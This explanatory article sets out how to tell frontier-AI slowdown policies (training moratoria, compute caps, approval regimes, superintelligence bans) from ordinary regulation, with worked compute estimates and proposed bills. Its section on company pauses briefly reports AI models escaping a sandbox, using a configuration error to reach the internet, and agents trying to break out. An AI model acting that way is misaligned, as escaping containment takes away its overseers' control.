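# What counts as a frontier-AI slowdown policy: telling training moratoria, compute caps and approval regimes from ordinary AI regulation

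## Training compute, thresholds and the main kinds of rule

A frontier-AI slowdown policy is a binding government measure that makes the development of the most capable AI models slower than it would otherwise be. Ordinary AI regulation covers how companies build, document, sell or use AI, and it leaves developers who comply free to train larger models. People often confuse the two, partly because laws and proposals of both kinds tend to use the same measure, the amount of computation that goes into training a model.

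People can agree on what Executive Order 14110 required and still disagree about what kind of rule it was. The order, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required companies to tell the US government about ongoing or planned work on any model whose training took more than 10^26 operations (a hundred trillion trillion). Some might call this a restriction on training, because a company that exceeded the threshold without reporting would break the rules. Others might call it only a reporting requirement, because a company that reported could continue training without interruption.

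President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California, New York and Illinois all define a "frontier model" by the same threshold of 10^26 operations, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. California's law has been in force since January 2026 and mostly requires developers to publish and report information, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The same two readers could therefore disagree about this law in the same way.

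### What a training run is, and how to count one

An AI model is a large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a fixed structure. A training run is the computation that fits those parameters to data. For a language model, the computer compares the model's prediction of the next piece of text with the actual text, adjusts the parameters slightly, and repeats this through the whole dataset. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in the run, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP).

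FLOP is a count of operations, and FLOP/s is the speed at which a chip performs them. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of the Nvidia A100, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at full speed.

Anyone who knows two facts about a language model can estimate its training compute:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

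Tokens are the word fragments the model reads, and text used twice in training counts twice. Epoch AI's *Estimation* attributes the 6 to two steps (Epoch AI is a nonprofit institute that keeps the main public database of training compute figures). Passing one token forward through the model takes about two operations per parameter, and working backward to find how each parameter should change takes about four more.

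Take a model with 1 trillion parameters and 17 trillion training tokens:

6 × (1 × 10^12) × (1.7 × 10^13) = 1.02 × 10^26 FLOP

That just exceeds the American figure. With 16 trillion tokens, the total would be 9.6 × 10^25, just under it. The model's design can change the total much more than an extra trillion tokens does. A "mixture of experts" model uses only some of its parameters on any given token, and Epoch AI counts only these active parameters. If a tenth of the trillion parameters were active, the 17-trillion-token run would total about 10^25, though the model's advertised size would be the same.

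When a developer keeps the parameter count secret, Epoch AI estimates training compute by multiplying the number of chips by the length of the run and the chips' peak speed. It then scales the result down, because large runs typically achieve only 30 to 50 percent of that peak. At 40 percent, a run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy 100,000 A100s for about 13 weeks.

### Why lawmakers use compute, and what it misses

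The main attraction of using training compute is that a law can attach duties to a run before there is a model to test. Developers have to budget for chips, so they know roughly how much compute a run will take before it starts. Heim and Koessler add that compute is easy to calculate, that a cloud provider can check it without seeing the model's design, and that a developer who cuts compute to escape a rule will generally end up with a weaker model.

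The other big attraction of a threshold this high is that few firms reach it, so it spares universities and nearly all start-ups. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for a 10^26 run costs about $70 million, and for a 10^25 run about $7 million. Those figures assume a chip-rental price they admit is optimistic, and they exclude staff and experiments. Actual costs are higher. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's xAI, cost about $490 million and used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity.

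*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the American and European regimes rely on figures that developers report themselves, and that no jurisdiction it examined has an independent technical way to check them.

Legislators care about risk, which training compute measures only indirectly. More compute tends to lower a model's prediction error, lower error tends to bring more capability, and more capability tends to bring more risk. Each of these links is loose, and Heim and Koessler themselves call compute a "very crude proxy".

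A compute threshold also becomes a looser measure of ability over time. Better training methods reach a given ability with fewer operations, so increasingly capable models fall below a fixed threshold. Heim and Koessler answer that this happens gradually and that legislators can lower the number. But they also see reasons to raise it, so it isn't obvious which way a threshold should move. As chips get cheaper, smaller firms cross the threshold, and a regulator may learn that models just above it are fairly harmless.

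Developments since 2024 have made training compute a less reliable proxy. Heim and Koessler wanted the law to count only pretraining, the single large run that gives a model its general abilities, partly because fine-tuning usually added around 1 percent, and about 14 percent in the largest ordinary case they knew of. But *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning (further training in which the model attempts tasks and the developer's software scores them) has grown in relative importance, as has the compute a model uses while answering, and warns against basing rules on pretraining alone. A recital of the EU AI Act already counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data towards the total. The counting rule can determine whether a model crosses a threshold. The run of 9.6 × 10^25 above, plus reinforcement learning using a tenth as much compute, crosses 10^26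 if the law counts both stages but stays below it if the law counts only pretraining.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 used less compute in its final training run than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. GPT-5 probably used more in total once the experiments leading up to that run are included. A law that counts only final runs would therefore rank GPT-5 below GPT-4.5.

Inference compute, which a model uses to answer queries, is an even bigger gap. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) point out in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* that it can partly replace training compute, and *Beyond Training* (2026) found no existing threshold regime that attaches any duty to it.

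Researchers disagree about compute thresholds. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) cites scholars who would keep them, scholars who would drem them, and others who would use them only alongside closer measures of risk. The proposal that seems to withstand the objections best is a modest one from Heim and Koessler, who want thresholds to serve as an "initial filter" that picks out models for closer inspection and leaves the choice of safety measures to later tests. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) agree in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that a model's capabilities are a better guide to the precautions it needs than its training compute. They add that direct estimates of risk would be better still if they were reliable, which they aren't yet.

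Many laws use a number as a filter to select who faces extra requirements. The EU's Digital Services Act requires extra risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union, but it doesn't limit how many users a platform may have. The argument for using compute as a filter does not justify using it as a ceiling. On Heim and Koessler's reasoning, the cruder the measure, the lighter and more reversible its consequences should be. A ban on all training above a given amount of compute therefore needs a further argument, for instance that an outside inspector can count chips more easily than judge capabilities.

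Rules can also use triggers other than compute. California reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A 2026 executive order that set up a voluntary federal scheme includes no compute figure and leaves the director of the National Security Agency to decide which models the scheme covers.

### Where known models fall

Three training-compute thresholds come up repeatedly: 10^23, 10^25 (the level at which the EU AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk") and 10^26. The table compares them with some of Epoch AI's figures.

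| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Highest line crossed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, smallest version | 7.2 × 10^23 | 10^23 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 10^23 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 10^23 |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 10^25 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 10^25 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 (speculative) | 10^26, perhaps |
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Grok 4 | about 5 × 10^26 | 10^26 |

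By May 2025, at least 324 models had probably passed the lowest threshold, 10^23, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). In mid-2025, Epoch AI's list for 10^25 had 33 publicly disclosed models, plus 22 that it thought were probably below the threshold but could not rule out. Grok-3, from February 2025, was the first model in its data above 10^26. Its median projection has about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 (10 in its slow scenario and 80 in its fast one) and more than 200 by 2030. If that projection is roughly right, the 10^26 threshold will eventually cover more than a few firms unless legislators raise it.

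These estimates are rough. Epoch AI's 90 percent intervals span a factor of three either way for its firmest figures and about 31 for its most speculative. It thinks Claude Opus 4's training run probably used between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP. That range straddles the American threshold, so an outsider cannot tell whether the model is legally a frontier model. Sometimes a developer settles the question. Willison (2025) reproduces a report that Anthropic did not regard Claude 3.7 Sonnet as a 10^26 model, which fits Epoch AI's estimate of 3.4 × 10^25.

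Epoch AI's September 2026 summary still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. There appear to be no published estimates of training compute for the closed frontier models of 2026, apart from informal guesses based on data-centre size. Some of those models may well be far above 10^26, but no public evidence confirms it.

### The ladder of rules

A threshold only says which models or training runs a rule applies to. What happens to them depends on the rule, and the main kinds run roughly from light to heavy:

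- A disclosure rule makes the developer publish information, such as a safety plan or test results.
- Notification means that the developer must tell an authority about a model or a training run but need not wait for an answer.
- Safety duties oblige the developer to take precautions, such as testing the model or guarding its parameters against theft.
- Under an approval regime nobody may train, or nobody may release, until an authority has said yes.
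- A cap sets an amount of training compute or hardware that nobody may exceed, however careful they are.
- A moratorium prohibits an activity until a date or a stated condition.
- A ban prohibits it with no end built in.

Any of these kinds of rule could use a threshold of 10^26. The executive order required companies to report training runs above that threshold, whereas a cap would prohibit them. A headline about "a 10^26 threshold" is therefore almost no help in judging whether a government is slowing AI down. The ranking of these rules by strictness is also only approximate. A cap far above anything developers plan to train would hinder them less than an approval office that took a year over each application.

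### Who needs the classification

Forecasters especially need a clear definition of a slowdown policy. A bet on whether the United States would "restrict" large training runs by the end of 2023 would have depended on whether whoever judged it counted Executive Order 14110 as a restriction.

Polls on AI policy have the same ambiguity. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, cites findings that four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development, and that 67 percent think AI is advancing too quickly. A respondent who agrees with both could be thinking of audits or of a moratorium.

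Treaty negotiators have to deal with proposals that combine different kinds of rule. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying or enforcing international AI agreements. Five include reporting on how owners use their compute, four include approval by an authority before training, and two include caps on chip production. A government could therefore accept a limit while believing it had agreed only to monitoring.

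The question is now practical in Washington. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, read the result as an apparent mandate to act on AI, though in what form remains unclear. Bipartisan bills already before Congress include independent audits, incident reports, evaluations before release and ways to suspend dangerous systems, but none had become law by late November, according to Tam, in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. Wiblin also suggests requiring AI companies to secure their models against theft by foreign governments before training more powerful ones, which he considers a commonsense measure. Read literally, this requirement is a moratorium, though it sounds like a security standard, because it prohibits further training until a stated condition holds.

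## Three tests for a slowdown policy: purpose, legal form and effect

Wiblin's security rule is worded as a halt, but its aim is security, and it would delay very little if companies could meet the standard in a week. Whether it counts as a slowdown policy depends on whether purpose, legal form or effect matters most, and people who argue about slowing AI seldom say which one they have in mind.

Most of the disagreement comes down to three definitions, all of which apply only to binding government measures:

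- By purpose, a measure is a slowdown policy if its makers aim to slow the development of frontier models.
- By legal form, it is one if its text forbids or limits development itself, for example by capping the size of training runs.
- By effect, it is one if a given capability arrives later than it would have without the measure.

The effect definition rests on a subtraction:

delay = date with the measure − date without it

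If AI systems would have been able to run a month-long research project on their own by June 2028, and a law pushes that back to December 2028, the delay is six months. A measure that causes no delay, or speeds up progress, isn't a slowdown policy by effect.

### Judging by purpose

The best argument for classifying policies by purpose is that purpose helps predict what a government will do next. Suppose two countries pass identical laws on large training runs, and developers in both find a loophole. A government that wanted to slow AI down will probably close it, while one that only wanted better documentation may well leave it open. Classifying by purpose also fits ordinary speech, since nobody would call a power cut an AI policy just because it interrupted training runs. *Slowing Down AI*, a topic page on the forum LessWrong, defines its subject by purpose, as efforts "aimed at reducing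 the pace" of AI so that safety research and governance have more time.

But a law meant to slow AI development may not do so. A parliament might pass an "AI Deceleration Act" whose only binding clause requires an annual report. Judged by purpose, this is a slowdown policy, even though developers would carry on as before. Judging by purpose can also miss policies that do slow development, which seems worse. A government short of electricity might ban all training runs above 10^26 FLOP for a year to keep homes and hospitals supplied, even if its ministers are enthusiastic about AI. By purpose the ban is energy policy, although it stops the largest runs.

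It's also unclear how directly policymakers must want the delay. Most safety rules take time to obey, and legislators know that when they vote, but accepting a delay to get better testing is different from wanting the delay. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) counts both actions that aim at slowness in general and actions that aim to require safety before specific developments, because such a requirement "implies slower progress". This breadth suited Grace's argument that people worried about AI had dismissed a large set of options without much thought. It is too broad for classifying laws, because almost any precondition takes some time to meet.

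Legislators also have mixed motives. The same bill can attract members who fear human extinction, members who want to protect jobs, and members who simply dislike the companies. Even a single company's motives can be hard for outsiders to identify. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. He said this was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter article from Tech Trenches, notes that Anthropic's share prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in October, to protect its models from theft, and treats the later announcement largely as marketing. Anthropic could have had both motives. To judge the motives of the 535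 members of Congress, an outsider would have to rely on purpose clauses and sponsors' speeches, which politicians write with an audience in mind.

### Judging by legal form

The strongest point in favour of the legal-form test is that people who disagree about AI policy can still check whether a law meets it. A statute's wording is public on the day it passes, so anyone can see whether it prohibits training runs above 10^27 FLOP without guessing what legislators intended or what companies would otherwise have built. This is also much of the test's appeal to people who write forecasting questions.

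The trouble is that a prohibition can have no practical consequences. Imagine a cap of 10^30 FLOP on any training run. That is about 2,000 times what Grok 4's training run used. If the largest runs grew fourfold every year, they would take about five and a half years to reach the cap. Until then the law would forbid something nobody was about to do. (It might still put off an investor who was planning data centres for the 2030s, so "no effect at all" is probably too strong.)

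A law can also stop development without mentioning a stop. Suppose developers must insure every large training run against catastrophe, and no insurer will sell the cover. No large run would then be lawful, even though the law sets no limit on training. An approval requirement has the same effect if the office in charge never reaches a decision, much as a World Trade Organization panel found that the European Communities had done with genetically modified crops.

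"Developers must test their security before training a larger model" and "No developer may train a larger model until it has tested its security" impose the same duty, but only the second looks like a moratorium. The test of legal form therefore can't depend on grammar. One way to apply it is to check whether a developer can meet the condition through its own efforts, using known methods, and then train a model of any size. If so, the rule is probably ordinary regulation. If the prohibition ends only on a certain date, when an official chooses, or after a scientific advance that nobody knows how to make, the text does limit development.

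*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes a clear case of such a limit, a "Halt" that would impose a global moratorium on developing and deploying frontier systems until the field has justified confidence that it can continue without catastrophic risk. Barnett and Scher think this could take decades of research. Grace's definition includes something similar, and she accepts that it might permanently end some kinds of system. Wiblin's security rule is harder to classify, because it is a demanding security standard if known methods can keep out a foreign intelligence service, but a moratorium if they can't.

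### Judging by effect

The best reason to classify a policy by its effect is that both sides of the debate over slowing AI care about timing. Supporters want more time for safety research and for governments to react, while opponents worry about delayed benefits and losing the lead over China. A measure that doesn't delay AI development gives supporters little of what they want and opponents little to object to.

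Effect alone, though, would count far too many policies as slowdowns. Grace gives a general fall in AI funding as an example of what would slow progress, and a central bank could cause one by raising interest rates. European data rules were presumably not written to slow down surveys, but Grace says that they and ethics review together accounted for perhaps more than half the effort of one of hers. She allows that she may have misunderstood the rules.

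A test based on effect can also exclude measures that almost everyone would call slowdown policies. Zach Stein-Perlman's *How to think about slowing AI*, a short essay from 2023, points out that after a temporary slowdown progress may partly catch up with its old trend. In a made-up example, capability normally grows by one unit a month, and a twelve-month moratorium stops it completely. When the moratorium ends, developers have better chips and a backlog of ideas, so for two years they advance by one and a half units a month. Three years after the moratorium began, capability has grown by 36 units, the same as it would have without the moratorium, so measuring the effect at that point would show no slowdown.

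| Capability level | Reached without the moratorium | Reached with it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 units | month 6 | month 16 | 10 months |
| 18 units | month 18 | month 24 | 6 months |
| 36 units | month 36 | month 36 | none |

Someone who cares about the 36-unit level would not count a year-long ban on progress as a slowdown policy. Full catch-up is an extreme assumption, and Stein-Perlman expects only partial catch-up. He still worries about it because the faster progress would come later, when AI is more powerful. It would shorten what he calls "crunch time", the period just before the most dangerous systems, when he thinks extra time is most valuable.

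The size of a delay also depends on place. Suppose a moratorium holds American companies back by a year, and a Chinese company reaches the same capability two months after they would have without it. The delay is twelve months for the United States and two months for the world. So a claim about a policy's effect means little unless it specifies both a capability and a place.

The biggest difficulty is that nobody can observe when a development would have happened without the measure. Technologies often develop slowly for reasons unrelated to the law. Grace notes that Alexander Fleming noticed mould's effect on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. If a government had restricted antibiotic research in 1929, historians might well have blamed the restriction for the ten-year delay that followed.

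Comparing progress with the recent past doesn't solve this, because the underlying pace changes too. WPXI reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's internal data in 2026 and estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If a law had held the pace to one and a half times the earlier rate, progress would have been a quarter slower than without the law, but still faster than the year before.

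### Three invented cases

| Case | Purpose | Legal form | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cap of 10^30 FLOP, which its sponsors say will end the AI race | Yes | Yes | None for now |
| A court rules that developers need a licence to train on copyrighted books, and the next models come a year late | No | No | Yes |
| A law requires safety tests, and its sponsor privately hopes they will cause delay | Unclear | No | Depends on the tests |

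The answers are less firm than they look in the table. If the sponsors chose 10^30 because they knew it would inconvenience nobody, the first answer on the purpose test becomes "no", even though the text of the law stays the same.

In the copyright case, the judge is deciding what authors own. The ruling limits which books developers may use but leaves them free to train as large a model as they like on licensed text. It doesn't count as a slowdown policy, even though it delays developers by a year. If it counted, so would visa rules, planning decisions and taxes whenever they hold up a data centre, and the term would no longer identify a distinct kind of policy.

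Judged by purpose, the safety law counts as a slowdown policy only because its sponsor privately hopes it will cause a delay. The other members who voted for it may simply have wanted the tests. If the tests take three weeks and developers run them while preparing their data, the law could cause no delay. If the sponsor has written in tests that no existing method can pass, the law is a halt, whatever anyone hoped. The sponsor's motive is mainly a reason to read the testing clauses closely.

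These cases suggest a distinction between explicit and de facto slowdowns. In an explicit slowdown, the text limits development and the limit binds. The electricity ban is an example, even though its makers did not object to AI. In a de facto slowdown, development slows although the text contains no such limit. The uninsurable training runs and the copyright ruling are examples, whether the insurance rule was meant to stop the runs or did so by mistake. Barnett and Scher describe a de facto slowdown that needs no AI law, in which countries hold back because rivals threaten to sabotage their projects.

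Showing that a policy is an explicit slowdown requires a clause that limits development and a developer who would otherwise have exceeded the limit it sets. For a de facto slowdown, the evidence must show that development was delayed and that the measure caused the delay, which is difficult because no one can observe when the development would have happened without the measure.

### What writers on slowing AI have meant by it

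Most writers on slowing AI have been choosing between strategies, so their categories don't match these tests exactly. Grace uses "slowing down dangerous AI" to cover slowing progress in general, moving people and money from riskier work to other work, and halting some kinds of work until they are safe. Her examples range from regulating chip production to researchers declining to take part.

Some readers thought this grouped together measures that were too different. One narrower proposal would limit the term to anything that slows improvement in the world's best or average AI systems, whether or not anyone releases them. This definition is based on effect, and it leaves room for argument about whether rules on release count. Blocking a product cuts revenue that could fund the next training run, but how much this slows development depends on how much developers rely on sales rather than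 investors.

*Slowing AI*, Stein-Perlman's collection of posts, describes "slowing AI" as often "a bad conceptual handle" for what its supporters want, which includes slowing the riskiest work in particular and saving time for the final stage of AI development. He compares scenarios by their results. In 2023 he judged an immediate US moratorium bad, partly because it would let less careful companies catch up, and strong US regulation good, though it too could backfire if development moved abroad. But his "strong US regulation" centres on oversight of large training runs, through a ceiling on training compute, tests during training that halt any run that fails, or both. If it includes the ceiling, it is a slowdown policy by legal form, as the moratorium is.

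Some people in forum discussions instead distinguish slowing AI-related activity in general from banning research that aims at artificial general intelligence, meaning systems more capable overall than humanity. Export controls on chips, inspections of large computing clusters and tests for commercial products count as slowing. A ban would make it a crime to write such a system or to pay someone to write one. Prosecutors might have to prove what researchers were trying to build, though criminal courts already deal with intent in murder and theft cases. Supporters think a ban might work even if people could evade it, because researchers like to publish and to feel that society approves of their work. Such a ban easily passes the tests of purpose and legal form. Its effect would depend on how many researchers it deterred.

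### Company pauses and the White House accord

Companies, not governments, imposed several of the most visible slowdowns of 2026. OpenAI paused frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it (Heath, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, 2026). It paused again in September after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining from November to January.

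Some of these acts might pass the tests of purpose and effect. Amodei, for example, says openly that he wants the industry to slow down. But the acts are not slowdown policies, because no government imposed them, and there are good reasons to treat that as decisive.

First, a company can end its own pause whenever it likes. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI resumed after 11 days, once it had fixed weaknesses that its own AI agents had found while trying to break out. OpenAI didn't need any authority's approval to resume. Anthropic says it will extend its delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, a judgment it will make itself.

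Rivals can also carry on when one developer slows down. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, distinguishes individual restraint, which one developer can do alone, from collective restraint, in which several slow down because of an agreement or an outside authority. A company ahead of the field can "burn" its lead on safety work, but it gains only as much time as it was ahead. According to Amodei, American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a six-week delay is a substantial sacrifice for Anthropic and a fairly small one for the world. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) quotes him as saying that only law can ensure wide compliance, and he has proposed principles for such a law.

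Outsiders also have trouble checking a voluntary pause. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date. The newsletter accepts that the schedule changed in some way, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Even a well-documented delay to the start of training may not delay the finished model by as much. UA.News reports that Amodei acknowledges smaller-scale research has continued and will make up some of the lost time.

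Company pauses still matter. A six-week halt at a leading developer may slow frontier AI development more than a weak statute does, and anyone measuring the speed of AI should include it. Voluntary pauses also change what a later law can achieve. If a company would have waited six weeks anyway, a law requiring a six-week wait does not delay it further.

The White House accord of September 2026 is a closer case, because President Trump signed it together with six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. NDTV Profit described it as voluntary and legally unenforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding". A president's signature doesn't make a promise legally binding. Even if Congress enacted the same commitments, they would still look like ordinary regulation by legal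 form, because a company with good controls and an auditor could train any model it wanted.

### Pacing, brakes and other labels

Politicians and companies have reasons to choose one name for a measure over another, so the name is weak evidence of what the measure does. Journalists add their own names. Axios covered Amodei's November essay under the headline *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), and also presented the essay as a sequel to one "calling for a slowdown". Heath described OpenAI's August pause as slowing down. OpenAI's October post explaining how it had resumed after the September pause has a title about security, *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

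Amodei uses the word "pacing", which lets him call "stopping or pausing" AI infeasible and undesirable while arguing that developers should "slow down enough to navigate it safely". The word probably helps with an audience that would reject a ban, but it could mean anything from an auditor's visit to a halt in training. Mowshowitz (2026) begins *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* by asking what pacing the frontier means and what concrete steps it requires, and he discusses Anthropic's voluntary acts separately from the laws Amodei proposes.

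Critics who want more have the opposite reason to keep the words apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and then seeking an international deal, because he thinks safety requires many years of slowdown and the American lead over China is much shorter than that. He considers the domestic slowdown Amodei seems to have in mind a step in the right direction, but not enough. Opponents of regulation, by contrast, gain by making any rule sound like a shutdown. Trump answered the September calls for a slower pace by writing that strong regulation would drive the companies "into oblivion and bankruptcy", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*.

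"Brakes" is ambiguous in a different way, because it can mean the ability to slow AI development without an actual slowdown. Carlsmith uses "building the brakes" to mean gaining the option to restrain AI if stronger evidence shows that safety requires it. Barnett and Scher use "Off Switch" to mean the technical, legal and institutional means to halt development on demand, which they want in place before any decision to use it. A law that created such means might not affect the pace of development for years. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill of July 2026, would require companies to maintain ways of suspending their systems or shutting them down, according to WLRN. Companies could comply while training new systems.

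## Training moratoria and bans

A training moratorium has to specify what it forbids, how large or capable a system must be before the prohibition applies, who must obey, when it starts and what ends it. Two proposals for a "pause" can differ on every one of these points. A law that requires companies to install an off switch has much less to specify, and can leave open when the switch should be used.

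People use "pause" loosely for any stop they expect to be temporary, including one that a company chooses for itself. A moratorium, unlike a ban, has a built-in end. Legislators can extend a moratorium or repeal a ban, but if they do nothing more, only the moratorium ends. The distinction can still be unclear. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, a U.S. Senate bill from Senator Bernie Sanders, would stop construction of new data centres until Congress passed a further law to protect the public from AI, so it would work as a ban if Congress never passed one.

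### The 2023 letter and the 2025 statement

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories, who included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, asked all AI labs to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" immediately, for at least six months. They said governments should impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange this quickly. Only the government moratorium would have been a slowdown policy, because the labs' pause would have been voluntary.

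The letter's trigger is its weakest part, because "more powerful" than GPT-4 has no unit of measurement. A developer can't tell in advance how a finished model will compare with GPT-4, and the new model might be better at mathematics but worse at translation. The letter could have used training compute as a proxy, though a limit set at GPT-4's level would have allowed more efficient training runs that produced a more capable model.

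The letter called for a pause of at least six months and set no maximum. The signatories wanted labs and outside experts to spend the six months writing shared safety protocols, but they did not make the restart depend on having any, so a lab that wrote none could have resumed training after six months and still met the letter's minimum.

No government imposed the moratorium. It's unclear how much it would have delayed the leading developer, OpenAI, since its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April 2023 that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. A six-month stop might have mostly held back competitors trying to overtake GPT-4.

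The same institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, from October 2025, called instead for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would stay in place until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build superintelligence safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so.

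The two conditions make this a call for a moratorium, though people often describe it as a call for a ban. The conditions are hard to meet, and the statement doesn't specify who would judge whether they are satisfied. If a survey found that 70 percent of AI researchers thought superintelligence could be controlled, readers would disagree about whether that was a consensus. The prohibition could easily last for decades. But it would start restricting developers much later than the 2023 letter would have. They could train models far beyond GPT-4 as long as they stopped short of superintelligence, and it is unclear where that threshold lies.

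### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar combined the two approaches in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause work on existing advanced AI. The pause would start at once and cover systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, according to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. The pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules.

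| | 2023 letter | 2025 statement | The Act's pause | The Act's ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it forbids | Training | Development | Training, modifying, fine-tuning and new releases | Development and deployment |
| Trigger | "More powerful than GPT-4" | Superintelligence | 10^25 operations | Superintelligence |
| Who must obey | All AI labs | Not specified | Developers under US law | Anyone under US law |
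| Start | Immediately | Not specified | Immediately | Presumably on enactment |
| End | After at least six months | Scientific consensus and public support | Department staffed, rules in place | None |

The 10^25 trigger is low for 2026. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used twice that much compute and Grok 4 about 50 times that much. The Act's pause would therefore forbid training another GPT-4, which the 2023 letter would have allowed. The department's secretary would adjust the threshold every year, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

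The pause would also affect people who have never trained a large model. The Standard reports that nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system while it lasted. A hospital that wanted to fine-tune Llama 3.1 405B, a model anyone can download, on its own medical notes would have to wait. Its run might be tiny, but the original model is well above the threshold. Read literally, the rule would also stop a company from retraining a released model to fix a safety flaw, though the sponsors would presumably accept an exception for that. Existing products could stay on the market. "No one is coming to take away your ChatGPT," Casar told reporters, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*.

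The penalties are much harsher than fines. Certain company decision-makers, and individuals acting on their own, could go to prison for up to 20 years for reckless violations, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Others could face a ten-year ban from the AI industry. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business.

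Sanders introduced the Senate bill, S. 5493, on 23 September 2026, and Casar introduced the House bill, H.R. 10538, a day later. Both were still in committee after the November elections, according to Landes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. Bills that have not passed will lapse when the 119th Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them. Representative Yassamin Ansari, an original backer of the House bill, wants the pause and the ban at the top of the Democratic agenda on the first day of the next Congress. Even with majorities in both houses, Democrats would need Republican votes to get past a Senate filibuster, and more to override a veto from President Trump.

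### "Match" or "exceed"

The sponsors changed their description of superintelligence between announcing the bill and introducing it. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary from early September, defined it as AI whose abilities "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks". Their press release of 23 September, which appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, instead has AI that "exceeds" human performance across "most domains". (The first version may have been a slip, since a release from Sanders's office on 3 September already used "surpass".)

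The word "match" would make the ban apply at a lower level of ability. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) explains that "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, usually means a system that equals human reasoning, while "superintelligence" means one that goes beyond it. A ban on systems that match humans would cover both. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released its model Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*. If Brockman was right, the first wording might have outlawed Astra.

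Suppose an AI system does better than skilled people on 40 of 100 kinds of mental work, equally well on 30 and worse on 30. The first definition covers this system because it matches or exceeds skilled people on 70 kinds of work, which is surely a broad range. The second doesn't, because the system exceeds them on only 40, which isn't most of them. Neither definition specifies which humans to compare the system with, and the same system might outperform the average adult on 95.

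The phrase "match or exceed" is less harmful in a law with lighter consequences. The Senate's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 would set up a programme to assess, among other things, systems that could match or exceed human cognition across most domains, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). If officials overestimated a system's capabilities under this Act, they would waste some time examining it, while a similar mistake under the Sanders bill could put someone in prison.

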